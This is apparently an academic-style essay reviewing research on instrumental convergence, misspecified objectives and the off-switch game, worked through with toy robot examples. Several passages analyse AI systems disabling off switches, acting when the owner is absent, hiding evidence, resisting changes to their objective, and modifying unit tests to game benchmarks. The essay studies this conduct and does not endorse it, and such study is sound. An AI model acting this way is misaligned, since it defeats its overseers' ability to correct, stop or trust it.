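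In the discussion of the draft, another reader imagined an agent with a million turns, which could use early ones to improve its technology or gather resources. The reader expected the agent to do so under most random goals. Gallow answered that the tendencies he had described compete here. More plans may begin with a step that gains power, but those plans may also be less predictable, and he had no idea which tendency would be stronger.

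The reader then argued that the relevant question is how the best sequences of acts begin, rather than whether the odds between two acts are even. The agent might spend all its turns making small changes to the world, or spend one turn improving its technology and the rest making larger changes. An agent with random desires may be equally likely to prefer either of any two particular sequences, yet nearly all of the *best* sequences could begin with the improvement. The reader still expected the improvement to be valuable even if one removed both of Gallow's tendencies by making the environment predictable and keeping the number of available actions the same.

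Gallow's negative conclusion also falls short of denying Bostrom's thesis. He concludes that, for most of the means on Bostrom's list, there are decisions in which an agent with random desires is no more likely than not to pursue them. Bostrom's claim is about a wide range of situations, so it allows a few exceptions. To determine how wide the range is, we would need to assign probabilities to the decisions an agent might face, and Gallow knows of no natural way to do so.

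### Worlds that resemble each other

In a small version of the reader's example, suppose a robot's goal concerns only the final setting of a dial, which starts at 0. The robot has three turns. It can move the dial up or down by 1 on each turn and finish at −3, −1, 1 or 3. Or it can spend the first turn fitting a stronger motor, then move the dial up or down by 10 on each of the other two, and finish at −20, 0 or 20.

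If a robot's desires for the seven settings are independent and each setting is equally likely to be best, the motor is worth fitting for 3/7 of goals, or 43%. But a robot would probably value settings 1 and 3 similarly. If settings a few units apart are nearly equivalent, the only distinct results are far down, near the middle and far up. Two of these three require the motor, so it is clearly worth fitting for about two thirds of goals and makes little difference for the rest.

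Several readers of Gallow's draft objected to the independence condition because similar worlds share features, so an agent that wants one of them will probably want the others. One suggested instead using a Gaussian process, which is a way of drawing random functions whose values at neighbouring points can be correlated.

The tendencies Gallow describes would also be weaker if an act's possible outcomes were similar. Consider the robot that can switch off, tidy the storeroom or go out. If its desires for the possible outcomes of the same act had a correlation of 0.9, and its desires for the outcomes of different acts were independent, each option's chance of being chosen would be within half a percentage point of one third. Being predictable would then give an option almost no advantage. In the prize game, if the nine later prizes were nearly identical, the agent would wait on the first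 day only about half the time.

The lower bound can fail too. If the robot always values a half-full cup exactly midway between an empty one and a full one, the half-full cup is never the single best of the three. The even odds between two acts are more robust. Even if similar worlds have correlated values, the odds stay even whenever every set of desires is as likely as its mirror image. In the mirror image, each world's value is the same distance from the common expectation but on the opposite side.

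Gallow chose the most natural distribution he could think of, to be charitable to the thesis. When a reader questioned whether his models matched reality, he gave his general answer to doubts about the distribution, which is that critics should state which one they would use. This demand is fair, because anyone who calls a means likely across unknown goals is relying on some distribution. But stating one doesn't settle whether it is the right one, and the choice can change the result in either direction, as in the examples above, where similarity raised the chance of fitting the motor and lowered the chance of waiting for a prize.

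### What training adds

One of the readers who objected to independence proposed using the distribution over goals that actual training procedures produce, which that reader considered the only one that isn't arbitrary. Alexander Turner, whose theorems support the statistical view, takes a related position in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. He argues that nobody can predict bad outcomes from facts about possible plans without a view of how AI systems will tend to select plans. He does not claim that the systems will choose safe plans.

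Thorstad collects several training failures that give some idea of how training errors are distributed. Designers rewarded one agent for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another was supposed to stack a red brick on a blue one. Its reward depended on how high the top of the red brick was when the agent let go, so it learned to turn the brick upright and let it fall. An agent trained where trees were plentiful learned to chop them as fast as possible, and then caused deforestation elsewhere. In each case the agent's behaviour stayed close to what had earned reward in training. Knowing how the training worked would have been a better guide to these errors than a random draw from all possible desires.

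Training therefore breaks the symmetry behind the even odds. A robot trained to deliver coffee is far more likely to want coffee to arrive than to want to prevent it. Training on tasks may also favour goals that ignore most details, such as the route. The inclusion argument works again for those goals, and so does the argument that disabling the off switch helps whichever drink the robot is fetching. But if training also teaches the robot to care how people are treated, the robot will be sensitive to details that count against disabling the switch. The size of these effects is an empirical matter. Gallow likewise concludes that understanding the danger requires research into what desires future systems are likely to have, if they have any.

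### From usefulness to catastrophe

Even good evidence that trained systems seek some power would leave open how much they seek. Thorstad distinguishes three claims, each harder to establish than the one before:

1. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of final goals.
2. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
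3. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* is the claim that many agents would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

People can pursue something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money helps with many goals, and most people sometimes pursue it, but far fewer would rob a bank, even if they could get away with it, because they also value fairness and other people's welfare. Fewer still try to gain permanent control over humanity, and Thorstad thinks most people would find the prospect unappealing even if they expected to succeed. Gallow's tendencies concern only Goal Pursuit. They raise an act's chances above 1/n but don't establish how much an agent would sacrifice for power.

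A common argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is that people will deploy misaligned systems, whose goals are undesirable from a human point of view. Thorstad replies that misalignment can be trivial. A system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned, but that is no reason to expect it to disempower anyone. The argument requires a much stronger form of misalignment. One possibility is *catastrophic underweighting*, in which a system gives far too little weight to some kinds of human disempowerment. Another is *rapid swamping*, in which a system values some other goal so highly that achieving a feasible amount of it outweighs disempowerment.

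Suppose a system assigns −1,000 to disempowering humanity and 1 to each paperclip. It can make 100 paperclips peacefully, or 5,000 if it disempowers humanity. Disempowering humanity then has a utility of 4,000, compared with 100 for the peaceful option. If the attempt has only a 30% chance of success and a failed attempt is worth 0, its expected utility is 1,200, which is still more than 100. But if the system gives no value to paperclips beyond the first 500, success is worth −500 and it has no reason to try. A fixed penalty therefore offers less protection when there is no limit to the value the system can gain from its other goal.

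Thorstad doubts that training errors in advanced systems will go this far. Russell imagined a superintelligent system that induces tumours in every living person to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible. Thorstad gave the same goal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and asked whether it would infect everyone to speed up its research. It answered that it would not, because its aim would be to save lives and end suffering.

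The exchange shows that the model could recognise a bad reading of its instructions. It is weaker evidence of how the model would act, since Thorstad asked it what it would do and did not give it a long task with the means to act. A system might also understand a moral objection and give it no weight, as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows. Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which does not show that it is false.

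### The charge of vagueness

Instrumental convergence may seem to predict nothing, because it leaves open the goals, the decision and the degree of pursuit. A LessWrong post of October 2026 makes this charge. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a related one in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They object that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, relies on vague theoretical arguments, illustrated with parables and analogies, instead of evidence.

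Bostrom's wording is open to this criticism because he refers to a wide range of goals and situations without defining how wide. A defender can count it as a success if a robot takes a spare battery, but can also say the battery wasn't worth the effort if the robot ignores it. Used in this way, the thesis would be compatible with anything the robot did.

The idea can still support some inferences. In Arbital's example, explorers who find superconducting cables on a planet infer that it had builders. Suppose that 30% of planets with advanced builders have such cables, while natural processes produce them on only one planet in 100,000. Finding cables then multiplies the odds that there were builders by 30,000. But someone who knows only that a planet has advanced builders should expect not to find cables, because 70% of such planets have none. A rough idea of convergence can therefore be enough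 to recognise the work of a goal-directed system but too weak to forecast what one will do.

The thesis also becomes precise once someone supplies the missing details. Suppose a laboratory gives each of 300 robots a goal that ranks three outcomes in random order: being off, being at the charger and being at the door. If the robots plan well, the closing-time model predicts that about 200 will go to the hall. If only 100 do, either the robots are planning badly or the model is wrong about their goals or options. The charge of vagueness therefore applies to the general thesis but not to the theorems, which are weak because nobody has shown that real systems' goals are distributed as the theorems assume.

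An experimenter can test part of the thesis without knowing that distribution. She could give many systems different errands and tell them when somebody will switch them off, varying only whether this happens before or after the errand is complete. If the systems protect themselves to finish their errands, they should interfere with the switch more often when it would stop them from finishing. Equal rates of interference would count against Goal Pursuit for those systems in that setting. A higher rate before completion would support it, but the experimenter would still need to vary what the systems lose by interfering to learn how much they would give up to stay on.

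## The view that the danger lies in what the objective leaves out

Designers choose goals deliberately, but those goals usually cover only some of what people want. Suppose an office coffee robot is told by its owner to keep a hot pot ready all day. The office also has a tank of tropical fish, whose heater is plugged into the socket next to the coffee machine. The instruction doesn't mention the fish. If a second hotplate in that socket would help, the robot has a reason to unplug the heater and no reason to leave it plugged in.

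Hurting the cat in the doorway was a side effect that didn't help the robot get the coffee, but the robot gains something by taking the socket used by the fish's heater. Freeing the socket is an intended means by Ward and colleagues' test, because the robot would leave the heater alone if another socket were certain to be free. Leaving something out of the objective gives the robot a reason to take it only when that thing is useful to the robot and easy enough to take.

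### Regions the agent does not care about

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turn this reasoning into a theorem. Their model universe consists of separate regions, each with a state that depends on what the agent does there. At every step, the agent divides a pool of resources among the regions. The resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there, and its actions may use up or produce resources. Its utility is the sum of the values it gives to the regions' final states. The agent is indifferent to a region if it gives all of that region's possible final states the same value.

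Extra resources never hurt this agent, since it can leave them unused. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in one region that returns all the resources it takes and produces extra. Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region where a cheap lunch is available, and the extra resources would let it do better elsewhere than it otherwise could. Then every optimal plan extracts resources from that region. The proof compares any plan that leaves the region alone with one that exploits it and uses the extra resources elsewhere. The second plan scores higher because the damage to the region doesn't affect the total.

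Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit of energy to flip a bit. Its utility is the number of 1s in the regions its objective covers. Suppose the objective covers only the kitchen, which has four 0s, and the lobby also has four bits. If the agent leaves the lobby alone, the best it can do is burn two kitchen bits to flip the other two, for a utility of 2. If it burns the whole lobby, it can flip all four kitchen bits, for a utility of 4.

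The agent still burns the lobby if it gets only a small bonus for leaving it intact. A bonus of 1.5 makes restraint worth 3.5, which is too little to change the agent's choice, but a bonus of 3 makes restraint worth 5, and the lobby survives. In general, a region is at risk whenever the agent's gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose by changing that region.

The general theorem guarantees only that the agent takes *something*. In the toy world it takes nearly everything, because there is almost always another bit to flip. The result also depends on several assumptions about the agent and its surroundings:

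- The agent finds the best plan, however hard it is to find.
- It can act in every region at once, so exploiting one region doesn't distract it from the others.
- Only final states count, so delay costs nothing in itself.
- Regions affect each other only through the agent's resources.

Gallow's milk robot falls outside this model because its goal penalises delay. The model's agent is also outside the model's universe, which makes self-preservation awkward to represent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge these limits, and add that the model gives little information about which plans an agent with limited reasoning would find.

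Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer people who expect powerful machines to leave humanity alone. The physicist Frank Tipler argued that resources are so abundant that such machines would not need ours. But an agent that can mine the asteroids may still gain by stripping the Earth as well. Tipler would have to show that the Earth's resources aren't worth extracting. Bensinger (2015) includes the same condition in his summary of the result in *From the MIRI Blog*. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think the resources probably are worth extracting, since each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds roughly ten times that much chemical energy in living matter.

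Others expect machines to cooperate because they gain from trade. In the model, the agent trades as long as trade yields more than taking what it wants by force. This is somewhat reassuring if people can resist the machine, because resistance reduces the net gain from force, but much less so if they can't.

### A budget that several values share

The fish can suffer even if the robot never plans to raid their tank. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider any process that keeps raising a score. A person values several attributes of the world, and more of each is better. The robot's score is a proxy objective that includes only some of them. A shared limit constrains all the attributes, and each has a minimum value.

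Suppose the office has 10 units of power to split between the coffee machine and the fish tank. The true value to the owner is the square root of the coffee machine's share plus the square root of the tank's, but the proxy includes only the coffee machine's share.

| Stage | Coffee machine | Fish tank | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 4 | 3.00 |
| Robot has used the spare power | 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
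| Robot has taken the tank's power | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At first the robot does what the owner hoped, because it has spare power. Once that runs out, it can improve its score only by taking power from the tank. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the resources this freed to raise its score.

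The owner in this example still finishes slightly better off than she started. She could end up worse off only if the neglected attribute could fall further. Suppose the robot can also drain up to 15 units from the tank's backup batteries, and each unit drained subtracts 1 from the true value. The coffee machine then gets 25 units, and the true value is 5 − 15 = −10. Larger batteries would make the true value even lower.

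The damage depends on diminishing returns as well as a low floor. Each extra unit is worth less to the coffee machine, while the tank's losses keep mattering. If true value were just the sum of the units in the two places, moving power from the tank to the coffee machine would never change it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the exact condition. For any level of true value, the feasible states that reach at least that level must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. When this holds and the floor of some neglected attribute is low enough, optimising any proxy that leaves something out eventually takes true value below any chosen level.

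Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but include only revenue and engagement in the score. As the system optimizes this score, true value rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens whichever two of the four attributes the score includes.

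This suggests two remedies. If the robot could keep everything the proxy omits at its present level, it would stop with 6 units for coffee and 4 for the fish, at a true value of 4.45. But the robot would need to know what the proxy omits, which the designers failed to write down. Alternatively, the owner could keep changing the instruction. She could have the robot raise the coffee machine's share to 5, then the tank's share to 5, and then switch the robot off. This gives the best possible value, 4.47.

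Changing the instruction works only if the robot doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than the owner can respond. If it might ruin the tank for a negligible gain in coffee, the only instruction certain not to leave her worse off is to switch off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the robot must not hinder her from changing the objective. But the omission gives a robot that plans ahead a reason to hinder her. If its objective counts only coffee and it foresees her next instruction, it expects the coffee machine to stop at 5 units instead of reaching 10, so it would gain 5 units by preventing the change.

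### Kinds of misspecification

An objective can also go wrong without leaving anything out. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) distinguishes three ways a proxy reward can differ from the true one. In *misweighting*, the proxy covers the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. In *ontological* misspecification, it uses a different measure of the same concept. In *scope* misspecification, it measures the right thing in only part of the relevant domain.

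Suppose the owner wants hot coffee delivered quickly without spills. A misweighted reward might give each minute saved ten times the weight she would. An ontological error would be measuring the heat of the cup instead of the coffee, so the robot could score well by warming the cup. An error of scope would be counting spills in the office but not in the corridor, which would give the robot a reason to run in the corridor. Errors of scope are closest to the omissions in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, though misweighting becomes an omission if the weight falls to zero.

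Pan and colleagues built nine flawed rewards of these kinds across four simulated environments, including a traffic system. They trained agents on each flawed reward, scored them on the true one, and looked for sudden changes in behaviour as the agents' capacity grew. This let researchers measure misspecification. Fourie now treats misspecification as one of the two main explanations in the literature for why instrumental goals emerge, alongside goals that generalise badly, as in CoinRun.

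Later work has moved to rewards learned from people's judgements, which developers use to train many language models. For example, *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats the learned reward as a weighted average of an answer's true acceptability and some spurious feature that raters happened to reward. With equal weights, a plain answer with an acceptability of 0.8 and a spurious score of 0.2 gets a reward of 0.5, while a flattering answer with scores of 0.4 and 0.9 gets 0.65. If a model starts by giving the two equally often, people accept 60% of its answers. If training leaves only the flattering one, they accept 40%. The paper includes a case in which acceptance falls like this even though the reward seemed to predict acceptability well during training.

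In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much designers would have to tell a very capable agent to make a fixed objective safe. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, not how the agent reached them. They observe that most known cases of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in its objective, have been harmless. In their model, the danger comes from competence. An untrained humanoid robot is fairly harmless because it falls over. A superintelligent robot that maximised an arbitrary score would rearrange the world to raise it, and almost no such arrangement would suit people.

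Their theorem gives a minimum for I, the number of bits of information that the objective must contain about what the designers really want:

I ≥ (1/p) × [V log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − ε))]

Here V is the lowest true value that counts as safe, and ε is a small number, roughly the true value to expect from optimising an arbitrary objective. Each outcome has some probability that a capable agent would achieve it if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the highest of these probabilities. When p is small, the objective has to identify many safe outcomes, because the agent will be unable to achieve most of them.

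With V = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which designers could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues reach prohibitive amounts by supposing that it might take terabytes to specify one outcome and that the agent might need millions or billions of them. But finding *any* safe outcome takes far less information than specifying an exact one, unless safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. The size of the problem therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which nobody has measured.

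The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, much like the independence condition in Gallow's random draw. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes that share a value, and argue that the requirement could still be enormous. Their result doesn't cover an objective that people keep updating. They also prove that some proxy containing very little information can do better than no information, if the agent's capabilities are limited by the right amount. Similarly, the owner in the coffee example would have done well to stop the robot when the spare power ran out.

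### How people fill gaps in contracts

Employers have long given incomplete instructions to workers who might exploit the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to a contract. A complete contract would specify what a worker receives for every action in every circumstance, but nobody can foresee all the circumstances, and some are too costly to describe or verify. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, even when engineers are careful.

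They use an example by Dario Amodei and others in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and somebody later puts a vase of water in its path. The reward counts only boxes, so the robot knocks the vase over. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around the vase, because law and custom add implied terms to her contract. If she ignores those terms, she may have to pay for the vase, lose future work or feel ashamed.

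A general rule against disturbing things wouldn't reproduce her judgement. If the boxes held medical equipment for dying patients, most people would want her to ignore the vase, but they might not if the patients believed that breaking this particular vase would anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want machines that can work out what the surrounding community would condemn and give such actions negative weight, rather than machines with a fixed list of norms.

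Economists also recommend weakening the incentive for what is easy to measure when something else matters too. A school that pays teachers by test scores encourages them to neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. This advice works poorly for a robot with a single goal. The teacher has other reasons to teach well, which count for more once the bonus is gone. If the owner halves the robot's reward for coffee, she halves the value of every option and leaves their order unchanged, so the robot will still unplug the heater. A smaller reward helps only if the robot has another goal that the coffee reward had outweighed.

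### The reply from common sense

Language models have learned from a vast record of how people interpret each other, so perhaps they can supply implied terms much as the worker does. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued along these lines in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (2023). According to Thorstad, they think language models have a high degree of moral understanding and are therefore much less prone to exploit badly specified goals. He adds that rewards could go dramatically wrong if designers had to write them as simple formulas, but that nobody should assume a superintelligent system would need to receive its goals that way.

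Thorstad also asked GPT-4o whether it would copy the agent that collected keys and ignored the chests. GPT-4o replied that it would not, because hoarding keys would be inefficient and the game awarded points for opening chests.

This reply works well against examples in which the machine misses an obvious point. A current language model doesn't need to be told that an owner who asks for coffee wants her fish to live. But GPT-4o's reason for not hoarding keys was that hoarding would score badly, so that case doesn't show what a system would do if a flawed objective rewarded hoarding and the system knew its designers hadn't intended this.

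Understanding what somebody wants is different from being motivated to provide it. A tax adviser may know exactly what a law was meant to achieve and use that knowledge to get around it. In expected utility terms, understanding improves the robot's predictions, while its motivation depends on the values it assigns to outcomes. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's proposal likewise requires both the ability to predict which actions a community would condemn and a negative weight on those actions.

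Suppose the robot has a 90% chance of keeping the coffee hot if it leaves the heater alone and a 95% chance if it unplugs it. The robot knows that the owner would object. If she is in the room, there is a 20% chance that she will stop the robot for the day, so unplugging the heater has an expected utility of only 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, and the robot leaves it alone. When she goes out, the expected utility of unplugging rises to 0.95, so the robot unplugs the heater. If its utility function had subtracted 0.1 for harming the fish, unplugging would have had an expected utility of at most 0.85, and the robot would have left the heater alone in both cases. Without that penalty, understanding the owner better mainly helps the robot predict when she will interfere. If the robot were unsure what it should value, it might ask her, but it is certain that only coffee matters.

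Defenders of the common-sense reply can object that this robot's goal is separate from its understanding, while a language model's may not be. A model that receives its task in words has to interpret them before it has a definite task. Its understanding of what the owner means could therefore shape the goal itself, so that the goal covers the fish as well as the coffee. This is a good reason not to treat every short instruction as a literal utility function.

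It is weaker where developers have trained a model on a score, because training can reward behaviour that a sensible reading of the task would exclude. Marklund and colleagues cite recent reports of coding agents that modified unit tests, the small programs that check whether code works, to improve their benchmark results. A model that can write such tests can probably explain what they are for. Experiments are needed to find out how often models act against a purpose they understand, and whether clearer instructions stop them.

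An objective that gives negative weight to what people would condemn must also specify exactly what the weight applies to. If the robot loses utility only when somebody *does* condemn it, it can avoid the loss by plugging the heater back in before the owner returns. It gains nothing by hiding the evidence if it loses utility for any action that people *would* condemn with full knowledge of it.

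## The view that an agent unsure of its objective will defer to people

The robot that unplugged the fish tank's heater was certain that only coffee mattered. Suppose it instead thought there was a 10% chance that its owner valued the fish as much as the coffee. Unplugging the heater while she was out would still gain it 0.05, but the expected loss would be 0.1, so it would leave the heater alone. If it put the chance at only 4%, the expected loss would be 0.04, which is less than the gain, so it would unplug the heater. The robot's uncertainty would protect the fish more reliably if the robot could also find out how much she values them.

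Stuart Russell proposes building machines that know their objective is incomplete and learn the rest from people. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, summarise his proposal in three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. Such a machine would treat the instruction "keep the coffee hot" as evidence of what its owner wants. Formally, the proposal is an *assistance game*, in which a person and a machine share one payoff, the person's utility, which the machine doesn't initially know.

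### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a simple assistance game to study whether a robot would let its owner switch it off. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or defer by telling her what it intends and waiting for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

Say the robot is thinking of throwing away a pile of papers on her desk. With probability 0.6 she has finished with them, and clearing them is worth +10 to her. With probability 0.4 she still needs them, and it is worth −10. If she always decides correctly, the robot's options are worth:

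- **Acting:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- **Switching off:** 0
- **Deferring:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is worth 4 more than acting because she stops the robot in the 40% of cases where the action would have left her 10 worse off. In those cases, being off is better by the robot's own standard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is perfectly rational, deferring is never worse than the better of the other two options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

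The result depends on the information the owner's decision gives the robot about its objective. A power cut that stopped the robot 40% of the time, whatever the state of the papers, would give it no such information and would reduce the value of going ahead from 2 to 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The robot would therefore have a reason to fit a backup battery while leaving its owner's switch alone. Uncertainty about the objective removes the robot's drive to avoid informative interruptions but leaves the rest of its drive to stay running unchanged.

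### How reliable the person must be

Now let the owner make the wrong decision with probability e, whichever decision is right. Deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e.

If she errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth 5. If she errs 40% of the time, it is worth 2, the same as acting. Above that rate, the robot does better by bypassing her. More generally, if the action is good with probability p and she errs with probability e, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e.

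| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring beats acting while e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 − 10e | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 − 10e | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 − 10e | 0.05 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 − 10e | 0 |

The robot defers only while its owner is less likely to be wrong than its own best guess. A robot that is certain expects to gain nothing by deferring to a perfect owner and to do worse by deferring to any other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove this, and give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so nobody would want the car to let the toddler switch it off.

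Adults make more mistakes when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a person who lets an action of utility U go ahead with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 10, she errs 27% of the time when 10 units are at stake and 48% of the time when only 1 is. A robot that is 60% sure would consult her about the first decision but not the second. This division of labour is sensible if large mistakes are easy to notice, but people can miss a large mistake because its effects are slow or technical.

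*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any kind of irrationality. Benavoli and colleagues object that it represents an irrational person as someone who minimises her own utility, which few people do. They model her errors as random noise that matters most when two options are close in value, and again find that a robot leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about her utility.

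Designers can't avoid this problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible about its objective. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less able to identify actions worth proposing, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

### When asking isn't worth it

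*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through Russell's example of Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking has an expected utility of 10 and asking first has 0.6 × 30 = 18. If the range is −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure that she wants the hotel, and booking has an expected utility of 40 while asking first has 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

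The margin of 0.5 assumes that asking is free. If the question costs Alice one unit of annoyance, Rob books without asking.

Neth adds that Rob might mishear Alice's answer, for example over a bad phone line. If he mistakes yes for no, or no for yes, with probability q, asking is worth 40.5 × (1 − q) − 0.5q = 40.5 − 41q. An error rate of just over 1.2% therefore makes booking at once the better choice, even if Alice is perfectly rational.

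Neth also doubts that every AI agent would value learning. I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never hurts assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes sometimes do better, by their own standards, if they avoid evidence that might mislead them. Exact updating is also computationally intractable, so real systems can only approximate it, and a system that knows this may have reason to turn down free information. These points show that agents aren't guaranteed to accept free information, but not that they would often refuse it. In the example of the papers, where deferring beats acting by 4, an agent with a small doubt about its updating would still defer.

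### What each side knows

The original game assumes that the owner knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

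| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person should stop it on version 1.0, where running unknown code is worth −1 on average, and allow it on version 2.0, where running it is worth 2 on average. Their average payoff is then 1. They do better if the assistant runs the older code without asking and waits only when it has the newer code, because the older code does little harm when it fails. This raises their average payoff to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, so a perfectly rational person is better off here with an assistant that sometimes acts without asking her.

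Garber and colleagues prove that if either the person or the assistant knows everything the other knows, that one can make every decision without loss. This supports deference when the person is better informed, but undermines the case for it when the assistant has more sensors and reasons faster than the person. When each knows something the other doesn't, the effects are hard to predict. Giving the person more information, or letting the two exchange short messages, can make the assistant defer less.

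In these models the robot bypasses people only when doing so serves them better on average. *The Veto Variable* summarises a similar result about obedience from Smitha Milli and others, who found that when people are imperfect, a robot that acts on their underlying preferences can do better for them than one that follows their literal instructions. Bypassing people is more worrying when the robot's model of their preferences is wrong.

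### A robot that is wrong about what people value

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the original form of the assistance game. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that chooses between a safe action worth 1 to its owner and a risky one worth either 2 or −50. The two values are equally likely, and the true one depends on a fact about her preferences that only she knows. There is a 90% chance that the programmers build the robot correctly. Otherwise they make a sign error, and the robot scores the −50 outcome as +54.

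The faulty robot is still uncertain about her preferences, but it expects either 2 or 54 from the risky action. Both are more than 1, so nothing she says can change its choice, and an off switch makes no difference if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it. The fault and the bad case coincide 5% of the time and contribute 0.05 × (−50) = −2.5 to the average result. All the other cases together contribute at most 1.45, so she would be better off without the robot.

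Carey then wires the robot to shut down whenever she orders it to. She can now order the safe action and shut the robot down if it does anything else. This yields a payoff of 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9. It fails if the robot can reach its goal by a route where the shutdown switch doesn't work, because the faulty robot will take that route.

Rewarding the robot for shutting down causes other problems. If the reward is large and fixed, even the correctly built robot switches itself off, and the owner gets nothing. Carey also tries giving the robot exactly the reward it expected from carrying on. The faulty robot then leaves the switch in place if avoiding it would slightly reduce its reward, but avoids it if there is the slightest gain, such as being able to reuse the switch's parts.

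The faulty robot in this example assigns no probability to an error in its scoring. If it had given a sign error even a 10% chance, it would have had reason to heed the owner's order. A competent owner would hardly ever order the robot to stop if its scoring were correct, so the order would be strong evidence of an error. Carey replies that designers would need to make the robot uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all those possibilities is intractable. He prefers a small shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works even when much of the system is faulty. A wrong prior can have the same effect as the sign error.

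### A robot that has learned all it can

A related objection comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that intends to cover the universe in paperclips of people's favourite colour but isn't sure which colour that is. The AI would want to learn the colour from people, but once it knew, it would have no reason to let them stop it.

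The objection is that a robot defers only while it has something left to learn about its objective. As its confidence rises from 0.6 to 1, the error rate it tolerates in its owner falls from 40% to zero. A robot that foresees this may stop deferring before it has finished learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game, the person's use of the off switch is the only source of information about the objective. If there were others, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

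If the owner of the papers errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth 5. The robot could instead disable the switch and read her messages to judge whether she still needs the papers. If it is wrong 5% of the time, this plan is worth 6 − 0.5 = 5.5, and the robot disables the switch. If it is wrong 20% of the time, the plan is worth only 4, and the robot defers.

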